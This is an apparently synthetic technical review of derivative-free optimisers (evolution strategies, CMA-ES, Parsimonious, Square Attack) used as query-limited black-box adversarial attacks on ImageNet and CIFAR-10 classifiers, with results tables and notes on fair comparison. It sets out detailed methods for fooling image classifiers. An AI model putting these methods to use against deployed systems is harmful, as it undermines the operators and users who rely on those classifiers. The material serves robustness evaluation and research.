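# Derivative-free optimisers as adversarial attacks on classifiers under fixed query budgets: which do well, and how to compare them fairly

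## The attack as an optimisation problem with a limited number of queries

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier assigns it to the wrong class. For example, adding noise too faint for a person to notice can make a network label a photograph of a hog as an airliner. Security researchers build such inputs to show that a system is open to attack, and evaluators build them to measure how robust a classifier is. When the attacker has access to the classifier's internals, the standard tools follow the gradient, which describes how the output changes with each pixel. An attacker who can only submit inputs and read outputs has no gradient and needs a derivative-free optimiser, a search method that uses only function values. Each function value takes one query (one input submitted and one output received, so a batch of 50 images is 50 queries), and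 in practice the number of queries is limited. Which optimiser does best within that limit depends on the task, which makes fair comparison hard.

### The problem and its losses

Treat an image as a list of n numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel and colour channel. A 32×32 colour image then has n = 3,072. The classifier f turns the image into K scores, one per class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Take an image x of true class y that the classifier gets right. The attacker looks for a changed image z that solves

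maximise L(f(z), y) over z, subject to ‖z − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ zᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

L is a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The perturbation limit ε caps the size of the change, and the last condition keeps every pixel in range, so that z is still an image. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) states the same problem as a minimisation, with the sign reversed. Any allowed z that the classifier puts in a wrong class is enough, so the attacker doesn't need to find the true maximum. The loss is only there to guide the search, and one that guides it badly wastes queries.

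The margin loss is the best wrong score minus the right one:

L = max_{k≠y} f_k(z) − f_y(z).

It is negative while the classifier is right and positive once it is wrong, which gives the attacker a stopping test for free. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability p_y that the classifier gives to the true class:

L = −log( exp f_y(z) / Σ_k exp f_k(z) ).

This loss alone does not always determine whether the attack has succeeded. Misclassification is impossible while p_y is above 1/2 (a loss below 0.69) and certain once p_y is below 1/K (a loss above 2.30 with ten classes). Between these values, the outcome depends on how the remaining probability is split among the other classes.

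An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack must make it predict a class t chosen in advance, so the attacker raises the score of t instead of only lowering that of y. Both losses have targeted versions, but Andriushchenko and colleagues found the margin loss inefficient for targeted attacks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and used cross-entropy on the target class instead. They suspect that the highest-scoring class other than t keeps changing between steps, so that successive changes to the image cancel out.

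When the classifier returns probabilities, taking their logarithms first also matters. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) attacked an image that Inception v3 classified as a bagel with 97% confidence, with "grand piano", at 0.0006%, as the target class. If a change to the image raised the piano's probability a hundredfold, to 0.06%, the gap between the raw probabilities would shrink by only about 0.0006, which would barely affect an optimiser. The gap between their natural logarithms would shrink from about 12 to 7.4.

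### Limits on the perturbation

The norm in the constraint defines what "slightly" means. Under ℓ∞, each pixel value may move independently by at most ε. The common ImageNet setting of ε = 0.05 allows each value to move by 12.75 of its 255 brightness levels, a change that Andriushchenko and colleagues note is visible. The ℓ∞ limit and the pixel range together restrict each coordinate to an interval from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(1, xᵢ + ε), and the attacker can bring any candidate outside these intervals back into range by clipping it.

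Under ℓ2 the limit applies to the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can change some values more by changing others less. Andriushchenko and colleagues used ε = 5, which allows a change of about 3 brightness levels per value if spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, or a large change if concentrated on a small patch. An ℓ0 limit restricts how many pixels may change. The three limits produce different search problems, so a success rate under one is a poor guide to the success rate under another.

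### What the attacker can read

In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the class scores or probabilities. In a label-only attack, also called decision-based or hard-label, the attacker sees only the predicted class. Maximising the loss then fails as an approach, because the label stays the same under almost every small change and the attacker can't tell whether a change has helped. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) therefore states label-only attacks as a different problem: minimise the distance between z and x, subject to z having a wrong class (or class t). A label-only search starts from a point with the wrong class, possibly far from x, and moves towards x, whereas a score-based search starts at or near x and moves away until the class changes.

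Attacks need more queries when the classifier returns fewer scores. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) ran targeted attacks on Inception v3 at ε = 0.05 under three kinds of access. With all the probabilities, they succeeded on 99.2% of images with a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top class and its probability, they succeeded on 93.6% with a median of 49,624. With the top label alone, they succeeded on 90% of a smaller sample of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million. This last median is partly due to their method, which replaced the missing score with an average over many noisy copies of the image, so each estimate took many queries.

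### Why evaluators use query attacks on models they hold

An evaluator who holds the model can compute gradients directly, and usually does. But the gradients can be missing or misleading, which is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes several ways a defence can cause this. A non-differentiable step can make the gradient undefined or incorrect, randomness at test time can make it unreliable, and a very long chain of computation can make it vanish or explode. Of nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018, seven relied on gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partially.

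One warning sign they list is a query attack that beats a gradient attack. An attacker with full access can do everything a query attacker can, so should never do worse. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a randomised averaging defence on ImageNet. It kept 76.1% accuracy against projected gradient descent, the standard gradient attack, but only 0.4% against their query attack, a random search over square patches.

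Attacks that don't use gradients can still make a model look more robust than it is, though. Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked a classifier of handwritten digits under an ℓ2 limit of 2.5. Gradient descent with 100 restarts left it 36.0% accurate, and their own attack left it 2.4% accurate. Two other query attacks, SimBA and SignHunter, had the same 10,000 queries per image and left it 75.8% and 94.9% accurate. An evaluator who had run only SimBA or only SignHunter would have called the model robust. The five usual signs of gradient masking do not cover every case either, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*.

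Gradients are also unavailable or hard to use in many systems other than image classifiers. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* that this is true of deployed models that return only labels, scores or generated text, and of searches over discrete objects such as prompts.

### What a gradient costs in queries

The obvious substitute for a gradient is to measure it. The central difference

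ĝᵢ = [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

nudges coordinate i up and down by a small h and divides the change in loss by the distance between the two points (eᵢ is the vector with 1 in place i and 0 elsewhere). The error shrinks with h², so accuracy is rarely the obstacle. The count is: two queries per coordinate, hence 2n for one gradient.

Estimating one full gradient at two queries per input value takes 6,144 queries for a 32×32×3 image and 301,056 for a 224×224×3 image. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe 10,000 queries per image as the standard budget. That is enough for one full gradient on the small image, but only about 3% of the queries needed for one on the large image. An attack by gradient descent may take hundreds of steps, each needing a new gradient.

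Money also limits the number of queries. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial image-filtering service that in 2018 charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries beyond a free allowance. At that rate, estimating a single gradient for the large image costs about $720. Slow responses and rate limits further limit how many queries an attacker can make.

ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, was an early attack that avoided estimating the full gradient. At each iteration, Chen and colleagues picked 128 coordinates at random, estimated the slopes along them with 256 queries in total, and updated only those coordinates. For ImageNet, they also cut the number of variables from 268,203 to 3,072 by optimising a 32×32×3 grid of noise and stretching it to the full 299×299 image. They ran 1,500 iterations per image, or 384,000 queries, which is fewer than they would have needed to estimate one full gradient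 at the original resolution. The attack fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 images.

That was still a very large number of queries by later standards, and the number could rise quickly, as it did for the bagel image. To make the classifier label it a grand piano, Chen and colleagues enlarged the noise grid in stages up to 128×128×3 and sampled more often in the regions that had already changed most. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after roughly 3.9 million queries. Without the staged enlargement, it had not succeeded after 20,000 iterations. Their success rates are also not exactly comparable with those of later work, because ZOO minimises the squared ℓ2 distance plus a weighted loss and sets no fixed ε.

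Most later methods are ways of avoiding the factor n. Royer (2026), in *Revisiting derivative-free optimization algorithms in the context of black-box adversarial attacks*, sorts derivative-free methods into families, which come down to the following:

- Gradient estimation measures slopes by finite differences, along single coordinates or random directions, and then takes gradient steps.
- Evolution strategies and genetic algorithms keep a distribution or population of candidates and shift it towards the better ones.
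- Direct search tries steps from the current point along a set of directions, moves if one improves the loss enough, and otherwise shortens the step.
- Model-based methods fit a cheap surrogate to the points already queried and choose the next query by optimising the surrogate.

These categories overlap. Ilyas and colleagues used an evolution strategy and showed that their version amounts to finite differences along random directions. High dimension affects model-based methods most, since a full quadratic surrogate in n variables has 1 + n + n(n+1)/2 coefficients, or about 4.7 million for a 32×32 colour image. On images, these methods therefore need simpler surrogates or far fewer variables.

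### Success against queries

Suppose an evaluator attacks N images and records for each the number of queries Tᵢ at which the attack first succeeds, with Tᵢ infinite if it never does. The success-against-queries curve is

S(q) = (number of images with Tᵢ ≤ q) / N.

S(q) starts near zero and can only rise. A fixed-budget comparison ranks methods by S(Q) at a chosen query budget Q. Ughi, Abrol and Tanner (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Derivative-Free-Optimization Algorithms for Targeted Black-Box Attacks*, compare methods in this way and plot the whole curve. A fixed-goal comparison ranks methods by how many queries they need to reach a chosen result, such as success on half the images. Ilyas and colleagues' evaluation is closer to the second kind, since they set a very high cap, a million queries in the score-based case, and report how many queries the successful attacks took. Royer's data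 profiles have the same form as S(q), but they count a problem as solved when the loss reaches a set value.

The two views can rank methods differently when the methods' curves cross. Andriushchenko and colleagues list two evolution strategies against Inception v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries. One failed on 2.3% of images and used a median of 20 queries on its successes, while the other failed on 0.8% and used a median of 259. The second is the better choice for a budget of 10,000 queries but almost certainly the worse one for a budget of 50.

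Replacing the curve with a single average over successful attacks can mislead, because the average leaves out failures, so a method that fails on every difficult image looks fast. In the ℓ2 attacks on Inception v3, the Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647 on the images that every compared attack solved. When each attack is averaged over all its own successes, the order reverses, with 1,100 queries for the Square Attack and 651 for SimBA. Those averages leave out the 7.1% of images on which the Square Attack failed and the 35.5% on which SimBA failed.

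The all-run average, which counts each failure as Q queries, corrects for this without discarding any images. From the same figures, it is about 3,970 for SimBA and 1,730 for the Square Attack. It equals the sum of 1 − S(q) from q = 0 to Q − 1, which is the area above the curve up to the budget. However, it depends on Q, since a larger budget makes each failure count as more queries. The expected running time accounts for failures differently, by dividing total queries by the number of successes.

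### What makes a task harder

Some of the largest differences between published query counts come from the task. The Square Attack's ℓ∞ results on Inception v3, with averages and medians over successes only, show how much two settings matter:

| Task | Failure rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, ε = 0.05 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| Untargeted, ε = 4/255 | 5.4% | 1,013 | 391 |
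| Targeted, ε = 0.05 | 0.0% | 4,584 | 2,859 |

Cutting ε to about a third of its value multiplied the average number of queries by five. Requiring the attack to produce a specific target class multiplied it by 23, and the zero failure rate in that row is partly due to a limit of 100,000 queries, ten times the usual limit.

Adversarial training, in which the developer trains the classifier on perturbed inputs so that it resists them, has an even stronger effect. Silva and Najafirad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness*, write it as a min-max problem in which the attack maximises the loss and the developer chooses the weights that minimise that maximum. Ughi and colleagues ran targeted attacks at ε = 0.05 on a network for CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 images in ten classes. The best method against the ordinary network succeeded in 97% of attacks within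 1,000 queries, while the best against the adversarially trained version reached 29% after 3,000.

Attacks also need more queries as the number of dimensions, n, grows, but how many more depends on the search. For smooth functions, Royer gives worst-case bounds that grow with n² for ordinary direct search and with n when the directions are random. Going from a 32×32 to a 224×224 image multiplies n by 49, so the bounds grow by factors of about 2,400 and 49 respectively. Real attacks can avoid most of this increase by searching a smaller space, as ZOO did with its noise grid. Ughi and colleagues prevented this by allowing changes to only 1,000 chosen pixels. Attacks on CIFAR-10 still worked in part, but none on ImageNet succeeded within 15,000 queries. Because 1,000 pixels are a far smaller share of an ImageNet picture, the two tests differed in more than image size.

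The number of queries an attack needs also depends on the image and the network. Zheng and colleagues found that many kinds of query attack need more queries when the input is far from the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, and that networks with smoother boundaries, such as ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, resist attack better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Two experiments that use different images or networks can therefore report different query counts for the same optimiser. Query counts also vary more by chance on hard tasks. Over ten seeds (the numbers that fix an optimiser's random choices), the Square Attack averaged 72 queries with a standard deviation of 2 on an ordinary ImageNet network, and 299 with a standard deviation of 47 on an adversarially trained digit classifier.

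## Evolution strategies with tiled noise on ImageNet

Ilyas and colleagues had used an evolution strategy only to estimate gradients. In *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019) used evolution strategies to search for the perturbation directly, without gradients. They took general-purpose strategies from Nevergrad, an open-source optimisation library, and kept the default settings. With a budget of 10,000 queries, their best attack on InceptionV3 failed on 0.8% of images. Both the optimiser and the kind of noise it searched over contributed to this result.

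### The natural evolution strategy

The natural evolution strategy (NES) replaces the loss at a point z with its average over Gaussian noise around z, J(z) = E[L(z + σu)]. Here u is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and σ sets the size of the noise. Moving z shifts the Gaussian, so one can differentiate the Gaussian's density instead of L. The result contains only values of the loss:

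∇J(z) = (1/σ) · E[ L(z + σu) · u ].

To estimate the expectation, the attacker draws m random directions and tries each one forwards and backwards:

ĝ = (1 / 2mσ) · Σᵢ [ L(z + σuᵢ) − L(z − σuᵢ) ] · uᵢ.

Each bracket measures the slope along uᵢ, and the sum weights each direction by its slope. The mirrored pairs also cancel the constant part of the loss, which would otherwise add a large random term to the estimate. Ilyas and colleagues used a population of 50 (25 mirrored pairs) with σ = 0.001, then moved each pixel by 0.01 in the direction of the estimated sign, with momentum, and clipped the result to the allowed box. At 50 queries per step, a budget of 10,000 queries allows 200 steps. Memory and computing time per query grow only linearly with n.

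The estimate is crude, since its cosine with the true gradient is roughly √(m/n) for m directions in n dimensions, or about 0.01 for the 268,203 values of an InceptionV3 input. Even a crude estimate can be useful, though. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) took a single gradient step with a random 20% of the signs correct and the rest chosen by coin flip, and this fooled the network on more than 60% of images. They also proved that NES nearly matches the least-squares estimate, which is the best available to an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance. Any large reduction in queries therefore has to come from prior knowledge of what gradients look like.

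### The (1+1) strategy and CMA-ES

The (1+1) strategy holds one point m and a step size σ. At each iteration it draws one candidate, m + σX, and replaces m with it if the loss is at least as good. In Meunier and colleagues' version, σ doubles after a success and shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/4) after a failure. Under this one-fifth rule, one success and four failures leave σ unchanged, so it settles where about one candidate in five succeeds. Each iteration uses one query, and the method stores little more than the current point.

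The random step X can be Gaussian or Cauchy. The Cauchy distribution has much heavier tails. About 6% of standard Cauchy draws are larger than 10 in absolute value, while standard Gaussian draws almost never are. A Cauchy step therefore moves most coordinates moderately and a few very far.

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, maintains a full Gaussian distribution with a mean m, a step size σ and an n×n covariance matrix C that determines its shape. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, describes one generation in detail. In outline:

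1. Draw λ candidates m + σyₖ, with each yₖ from the Gaussian N(0, C), and query them all.
2. Rank the candidates by loss and move m to a weighted average of the best ones, typically the better half.
3. Add this move to a decaying sum of past moves, the evolution path. A path longer than random moves would produce means that recent moves agree, so σ grows. A shorter one means that they cancel out, so σ shrinks.
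4. Update the shape, where p is a second evolution path and the wᵢ are the weights from step 2:

C ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ) · C + c₁ · p pᵀ + c_μ · Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ yᵢᵀ.

The term with p stretches the distribution along the recent direction of travel, and the last term stretches it along the directions of the best candidates. Over time C can come to encode which coordinates should move together.

CMA-ES and the (1+1) strategy use only the ranking of the losses, so taking the logarithm of a target probability, which mattered a lot for ZOO, makes no difference to them. It does matter for NES, because its gradient estimate depends on the size of each loss difference.

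The drawback of CMA-ES is the size of its covariance matrix, C. At InceptionV3's full resolution, C would have about 72 billion entries and take up 575 gigabytes in double precision. Drawing candidates also requires a square root of C, and the usual decomposition takes time of order n³. Diagonal CMA-ES keeps only the n diagonal entries, one variance per coordinate, so memory and time grow in proportion to n. It can give each coordinate its own step size but can't capture correlations between coordinates. Other methods adapt a full matrix with less computation. De Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues (2026), in *The Modular CMA-ES*, compared several on standard test functions and found that some match or beat the usual update in much less computing time.

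### Two ways to stay inside the box

These optimisers are designed to search all of ℝⁿ, but an ℓ∞ attack must stay within ±ε of the image. Meunier and colleagues handled this in two ways.

In the continuous formulation, the attacker submits x + ε·tanh(τ) and optimises τ without constraints. Because tanh maps every real number to a value between −1 and 1, no pixel can change by more than ε. If the best perturbation changes some pixels by exactly ±ε, τ would have to be infinite at those pixels, but a value of 3 already gives 99.5% of ε.

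The discrete formulation allows only the corners of the box, where every coordinate changes by exactly +ε or −ε. The idea comes from the observation that successful gradient attacks mostly end up near corners. Since evolution strategies work with continuous variables, each coordinate i gets two real numbers aᵢ and bᵢ, and each query flips a weighted coin:

P(+ε) = exp(aᵢ) / (exp(aᵢ) + exp(bᵢ)).

The optimiser starts with fair coins and adjusts the a's and b's, making the coins more biased as evidence accumulates. Two queries with the same a's and b's can return different losses because the coin flips may select different corners.

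### Tiling

Tiling divides the image into a grid of squares and adds one constant to all the pixels in each square. Ilyas and colleagues introduced it in *Prior Convictions* as a form of prior knowledge. They found that gradients, like pixel values, tend to be similar at neighbouring pixels. When they replaced each k×k block of the gradient with its average, separately for each colour channel, the result still pointed in a fairly similar direction to the original, even for large blocks. An attacker can therefore reduce the number of search variables by a factor of k² and lose relatively little.

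Meunier and colleagues used grids with 30 or 50 tiles along each side of the image. With one value per tile and colour channel, 50 tiles per side reduces the number of variables from 268,203 to 7,500, a factor of 36, and 30 tiles reduces it to 2,700, a factor of 99. At 7,500 variables, a full covariance matrix takes about 450 megabytes, which makes CMA-ES possible, though slow. For NES with 25 pairs, the cosine with the gradient, measured within the tiled space, rises from about 0.01 to 0.06.

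*Prior Convictions* tests the effect of tiling fairly cleanly, by comparing the same attack with and without it. The attack, bandits, carries the gradient estimate over from one step to the next, because successive gradients are similar. On InceptionV3, with ε = 0.05 and 10,000 queries, bandits failed on 11.6% of images without tiling and 4.6% with it. NES without tiling failed on 22.2%.

### The experiment and its results

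Meunier and colleagues attacked three pre-trained ImageNet classifiers, InceptionV3, ResNet50 and VGG16 with batch normalisation, at ε = 0.05. The untargeted attacks used 10,000 correctly classified images per network and a budget of 10,000 queries per image. The targeted attacks used 1,000 images, each with a random wrong class as its target, and a budget of 100,000 queries per image. They reported targeted results only for InceptionV3. The main loss was cross-entropy. The baselines were bandits and the Parsimonious attack, a combinatorial search over corners of the box.

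The untargeted results on InceptionV3 are below. The mean and median cover only successful runs. The last column is the average over all runs, calculated from the other figures.

| Attack | Tiles per side | Failure rate | Mean queries | Median queries | All-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 50 | 0.8% | 630 | 259 | 705 |
| CMA-ES | 30 | 1.1% | 589 | 232 | 693 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 50 | 1.3% | 623 | 191 | 745 |
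| Diagonal CMA-ES | 30 | 2.8% | 533 | 189 | 798 |
| Cauchy (1+1) | 50 | 2.7% | 510 | 63 | 766 |
| Cauchy (1+1) | 30 | 4.8% | 466 | 60 | 924 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES, corners | 50 | 2.6% | 485 | 38 | 732 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES, corners | 30 | 2.3% | 424 | 20 | 644 |
| Parsimonious | – | 1.6% | 702 | 222 | 851 |
| Bandits | 50 | 4.9% | 995 | 249 | 1,436 |
| Random search | 50 | 61.8% | 527 | 5 | 6,381 |

Among the evolution strategies, CMA-ES has the lowest failure rate but one of the highest mean query counts, as usually happens when the mean excludes failed runs. When all runs are averaged, the discrete attack with 30 tiles ranks first, closely followed by the two versions of CMA-ES.

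The number of tiles matters about as much as the choice between full and diagonal covariance. CMA-ES reaches 0.8% with 50 tiles, and diagonal CMA-ES reaches 2.8% with 30. When both use 50 tiles, the gap shrinks from 2.0 percentage points to 0.5, which is small but still larger than sampling error with 10,000 images.

The ranking by queries also depends on the loss function. Meunier and colleagues repeated the experiment with a margin loss on the probabilities and described the results as similar. The success rates were, but the simplest strategy, Cauchy (1+1), now used the fewest queries per image. With 50 tiles, its failure rate fell from 2.7% to 1.2% and its mean from 510 queries to 347, which gives an all-run average of about 460. CMA-ES improved less, to a failure rate of 0.6% and a mean of 491 queries, or about 550 over all runs.

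The Cauchy (1+1) strategy also does very well on the easier networks. With 30 tiles, it fooled VGG16 on every image with a mean of 86 queries, while CMA-ES needed a mean of 176 and failed on 0.1% of images.

Several other optimisers did badly. With 50 tiles, differential evolution failed on 24% of images, and the (1+1) strategy with Gaussian steps failed on 7.2%. Powell's method failed on 93%, worse than random search. Before it makes much progress, it needs a number of queries proportional to the number of variables, and with thousands of variables this uses up most of the budget.

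The differences between the methods were much clearer in the targeted attacks. All the evolution strategies here used 50 tiles, and each failure counts as 100,000 queries in the last column.

| Attack | Failure rate | Mean queries | Median queries | All-run average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.0% | 6,662 | 4,692 | 6,662 |
| Parsimonious | 0.0% | 7,184 | 5,116 | 7,184 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES | 6.0% | 6,768 | 3,797 | 12,362 |
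| Cauchy (1+1) | 16.8% | 9,789 | 6,049 | 24,944 |
| Bandits | 7.5% | 25,341 | 18,053 | 30,940 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES, corners | 35.8% | 8,957 | 4,619 | 41,550 |

The discrete attack had the best average over all runs in the untargeted setting but the worst in the targeted setting. An evaluator who chose it based on the untargeted results would have missed more than a third of the possible targeted attacks.

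### One random perturbation is often enough

Meunier and colleagues found that networks often misclassified an image after each tile was set to +ε or −ε with equal probability, using a single query and no optimisation. The number of tiles that worked best was the same for all three networks and every noise level they tried. InceptionV3 was more robust than the other two, perhaps because it combines filters of several sizes in parallel.

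The discrete attack starts by choosing between its two values with equal probability, so its first generation consists of exactly this kind of noise. With CMA-ES's usual population of 4 + 3 ln n, a generation here has roughly 30 candidates. The median query counts, 20 on InceptionV3 and 2 on VGG16, therefore fall within the first generation, before the optimiser's first update, and measure how well the noise works without optimisation.

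*Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) compares NES, a (1+1) strategy and CMA-ES, and also concludes that noise alone is often sufficient at ε of 0.05 and above. Its CMA-ES had a population of 25 and needed a median of 21 queries on ResNet-50 and 3 on VGG-16. Both medians are below the population size, so the initial random noise fooled each network on at least half of the images.

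Random search in the first table is a weak version of this baseline because it used the tanh formulation. If τ comes from a standard normal distribution, half of the tiles change by less than 0.59ε. Random search still solved 38% of images, half of those within about 5 queries, but thousands more queries added little. A better baseline would submit fresh random corners until the budget runs out. Comparisons should credit an optimiser only with the success rate it adds to this baseline at the same budget, and at a few dozen queries that difference may be close to zero.

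Lucky noise gives less of an advantage when ε is smaller. At ε = 0.01 with 50 tiles, untargeted attacks on InceptionV3 succeeded on 80.4% of images with CMA-ES, 80.3% with Parsimonious, 79.2% with diagonal CMA-ES, 72.1% with the Cauchy (1+1) strategy and 71.3% with the discrete attack.

### Why targeted attacks favour different optimisers

Meunier and colleagues suggest that the ranking changes because untargeted attacks benefit from fast random exploration, which suits the (1+1) strategy, while targeted attacks need precision, which favours methods with a separate step size for each coordinate, such as diagonal CMA-ES. They also expect heavy-tailed steps and fast step-size growth to help, since the best τ lies at or near infinity.

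The part about exploration fits the data, although the gap seems to depend on the attack's difficulty rather than on having a target class. The (1+1) strategy and the discrete attack also fall behind in the untargeted attacks at ε = 0.01. The (1+1) strategy trailed again on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 20,000 queries and one tile per pixel. CMA-ES succeeded on 40.2% of images there, diagonal CMA-ES on 34.7% and the Cauchy (1+1) strategy on 31.7%. The standard gradient attack reached 36%, below both CMA-ES and Parsimonious (42%), which could be a sign of gradient masking or just of stopping after 20 steps. The advantage of Cauchy over Gaussian steps also fits their account.

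The part about step sizes per coordinate is less well supported. Diagonal CMA-ES beat the (1+1) strategy on targeted attacks, but full CMA-ES beat both. Roith, Bungert and Wacker (2026), in *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies*, also ran NES, which has a single step size, with tiled noise as a comparison for their own method. In targeted attacks on InceptionV3, at the same ε and budget, NES failed on 1.7% of images, compared with the 6.0% for diagonal CMA-ES. It used more queries, 10,164 on average, but it didn't need step sizes per coordinate to succeed.

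The learning rates make it doubtful that full CMA-ES won because it learned how tiles should move together. Hansen gives c₁ ≈ 2/n² and c_μ ≈ μ_eff/n², where μ_eff is about a quarter of the population. For n = 7,500 and 30 candidates per generation, the two add up to about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. Over the full 100,000 queries, or some 3,300 generations, new information would make up about 0.06% of the weight in the covariance matrix C. After 6,662 queries, the mean for a successful attack, it would make up about 0.004%. The exception is when successive moves keep pointing along the same line. The evolution path then grows long, and Hansen notes that CMA-ES can learn a single long axis in a number of evaluations proportional to n. A budget of 100,000 is about 13n, so the matrix may have picked up a few such axes, but it can't have learned much else.

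If so, CMA-ES mostly behaved like a nearly round Gaussian with good step-size control, and its covariance matrix contributed little despite the computation it requires. This is easy to test, because de Nobel and colleagues' software can switch off matrix adaptation and leave the rest of CMA-ES unchanged.

Averaging is a more plausible reason for the success of CMA-ES and NES on hard tasks. The (1+1) strategy bases each move on a single candidate, while the other two combine many, so random errors partly cancel. However, diagonal CMA-ES also averages and still failed on 6%. It may adapt its coordinates too quickly from too little evidence, since a model with only n parameters can use much higher learning rates, but nobody has shown this.

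Meunier and colleagues attribute the discrete attack's higher failure rate to its restriction to corners. Yet Parsimonious also uses only corners, and it succeeded on all 1,000 targeted images. Its search space differs, because it can divide its squares more finely than a fixed 50×50 grid, but using only corners does not in itself prevent success. Another possible cause is the randomness of the formulation, because the optimiser has to rank its settings of a and b by losses that vary between random draws.

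### Conflicting results for NES and CMA-ES

Roith and colleagues report that their results for NES and CMA-ES differ from those of Qiu and colleagues, and that they could not trace the difference to particular choices in the set-up. The figures below are for untargeted attacks at ε = 0.05 with a budget of 10,000 queries. Means include only successful attacks.

| Attack and study | Failures, Inception-v3 | Failures, ResNet-50 | Failures, VGG-16 | Mean, Inception-v3 | Median, Inception-v3 |
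|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, Qiu and colleagues | 13.1% | 10.2% | 5.1% | 528 | 71 |
| NES, Roith and colleagues | 1.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1,388 | 1,072 |
| CMA-ES, Qiu and colleagues | 1.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 346 | 53 |
| CMA-ES, Meunier and colleagues | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 630 | 259 |

The two studies' failure rates for CMA-ES agree closely, but those for NES differ by a factor of eight on Inception-v3 and by about fifty on the other two networks. NES performs poorly in one study and almost never fails in the other. Part of the apparent conflict arises because the studies average queries differently. Qiu and colleagues count each failure as 10,000 queries in their headline means (1,766 for NES on Inception-v3), whereas Meunier and colleagues average only over successes. This doesn't explain the gap in failure rates, but the published settings suggest an explanation.

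Qiu and colleagues ran NES with a population of 1, while Roith and colleagues used 50 samples in mirrored pairs. With one sample and no mirrored partner, the basic formula reduces to L(z + σu)·u/σ. Because cross-entropy is always positive, this points along u whether or not u helped the attack, and only the length of the step depends on the loss. Qiu and colleagues also list a step size of 1, compared with σ = 0.001 for Roith and colleagues. If that step size is in pixel units, it is twenty times the perturbation limit, and clipping moves nearly every coordinate of every sample to the edge of its allowed range.

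The starting point probably explains the medians. Qiu and colleagues drew the initial perturbation from a standard normal distribution and clipped it to ±0.05. About 96% of such values lie outside these limits, so the attack began with nearly every value in a 32×32 grid of tiles set randomly to −0.05 or 0.05, and this noise could sometimes fool the classifier by itself. Roith and colleagues started NES from the clean image and spent 51 queries on each step, 50 to estimate the gradient and one to check for success. Their NES therefore could not succeed within a handful of queries, but it kept improving on the images where noise alone didn't work.

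Other differences probably matter less. Qiu and colleagues used a coarser grid than the 50×50 one, and cross-entropy instead of the margin loss that Roith and colleagues used. They also clipped candidates instead of using tanh. Roith and colleagues tested that choice for diagonal CMA-ES on CIFAR-10 and found only a modest effect, with a failure rate of 0.5% with clipping and zero with tanh.

The targeted results on ResNet-50 also suggest that population size and step size matter. Within 10,000 queries, Qiu and colleagues' NES succeeded on 4.2% of images, their (1+1) strategy on 6.2% and their CMA-ES on 77.1%. Roith and colleagues' NES succeeded on 99.2% within 100,000 queries, with a median of 5,305, so it must have succeeded on about half of the images within 10,000, roughly twelve times the rate of Qiu and colleagues' one-sample NES. Neither study varied the population size or step size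 of NES on its own, so which matters more is unknown.

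## Five optimisers on the same images: genetic, combinatorial, random, gradient-estimating and model-based search

Meunier and colleagues tested mainly evolution strategies. The developers of other kinds of attack had mostly tested them on different networks and images. Ughi and colleagues ran five of these attacks on the same images with the same query budgets. GenAttack is a genetic algorithm, Parsimonious a combinatorial search and the Square Attack a random search. The fourth attack feeds estimated gradients into the Frank-Wolfe method, and the fifth, their own, uses a model-based optimiser called BOBYQA. All the attacks were targeted and had to stay within an ℓ∞ limit, ε. Their ranking changed with ε and with adversarial training, so no attack was best in every setting.

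### Two attacks that search only the corners

Close to the image x, the loss is roughly linear in the perturbation δ:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ,

where gᵢ is the slope along coordinate i. Each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and +ε regardless of the others, so the sum is largest when every δᵢ equals ε times the sign of gᵢ. That point is a corner of the box. An attacker who accepts this argument only has to find one sign per variable and can ignore the sizes. Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, checked it by running projected gradient descent to convergence on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most values of the resulting perturbations ended at −ε or +ε.

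Their attack, Parsimonious, divides the image into square blocks and treats the choice of signs as the choice of a set. The blocks in the set S get +ε and all others get −ε. The gain of a block is the amount by which the loss rises when the block joins S. Starting with S empty, the attack works as follows:

1. Flip each block to +ε on its own, at one query per block, and record its gain.
2. Take the block with the largest recorded gain and measure it again, because the blocks added since may have changed it. If the new gain is positive and still the largest, add the block to S. If another block now has a larger gain, put this one back in the list with its new value.
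3. Stop adding when the largest gain is no longer positive.
4. Go through S in the same way and flip back any block whose removal raises the loss.
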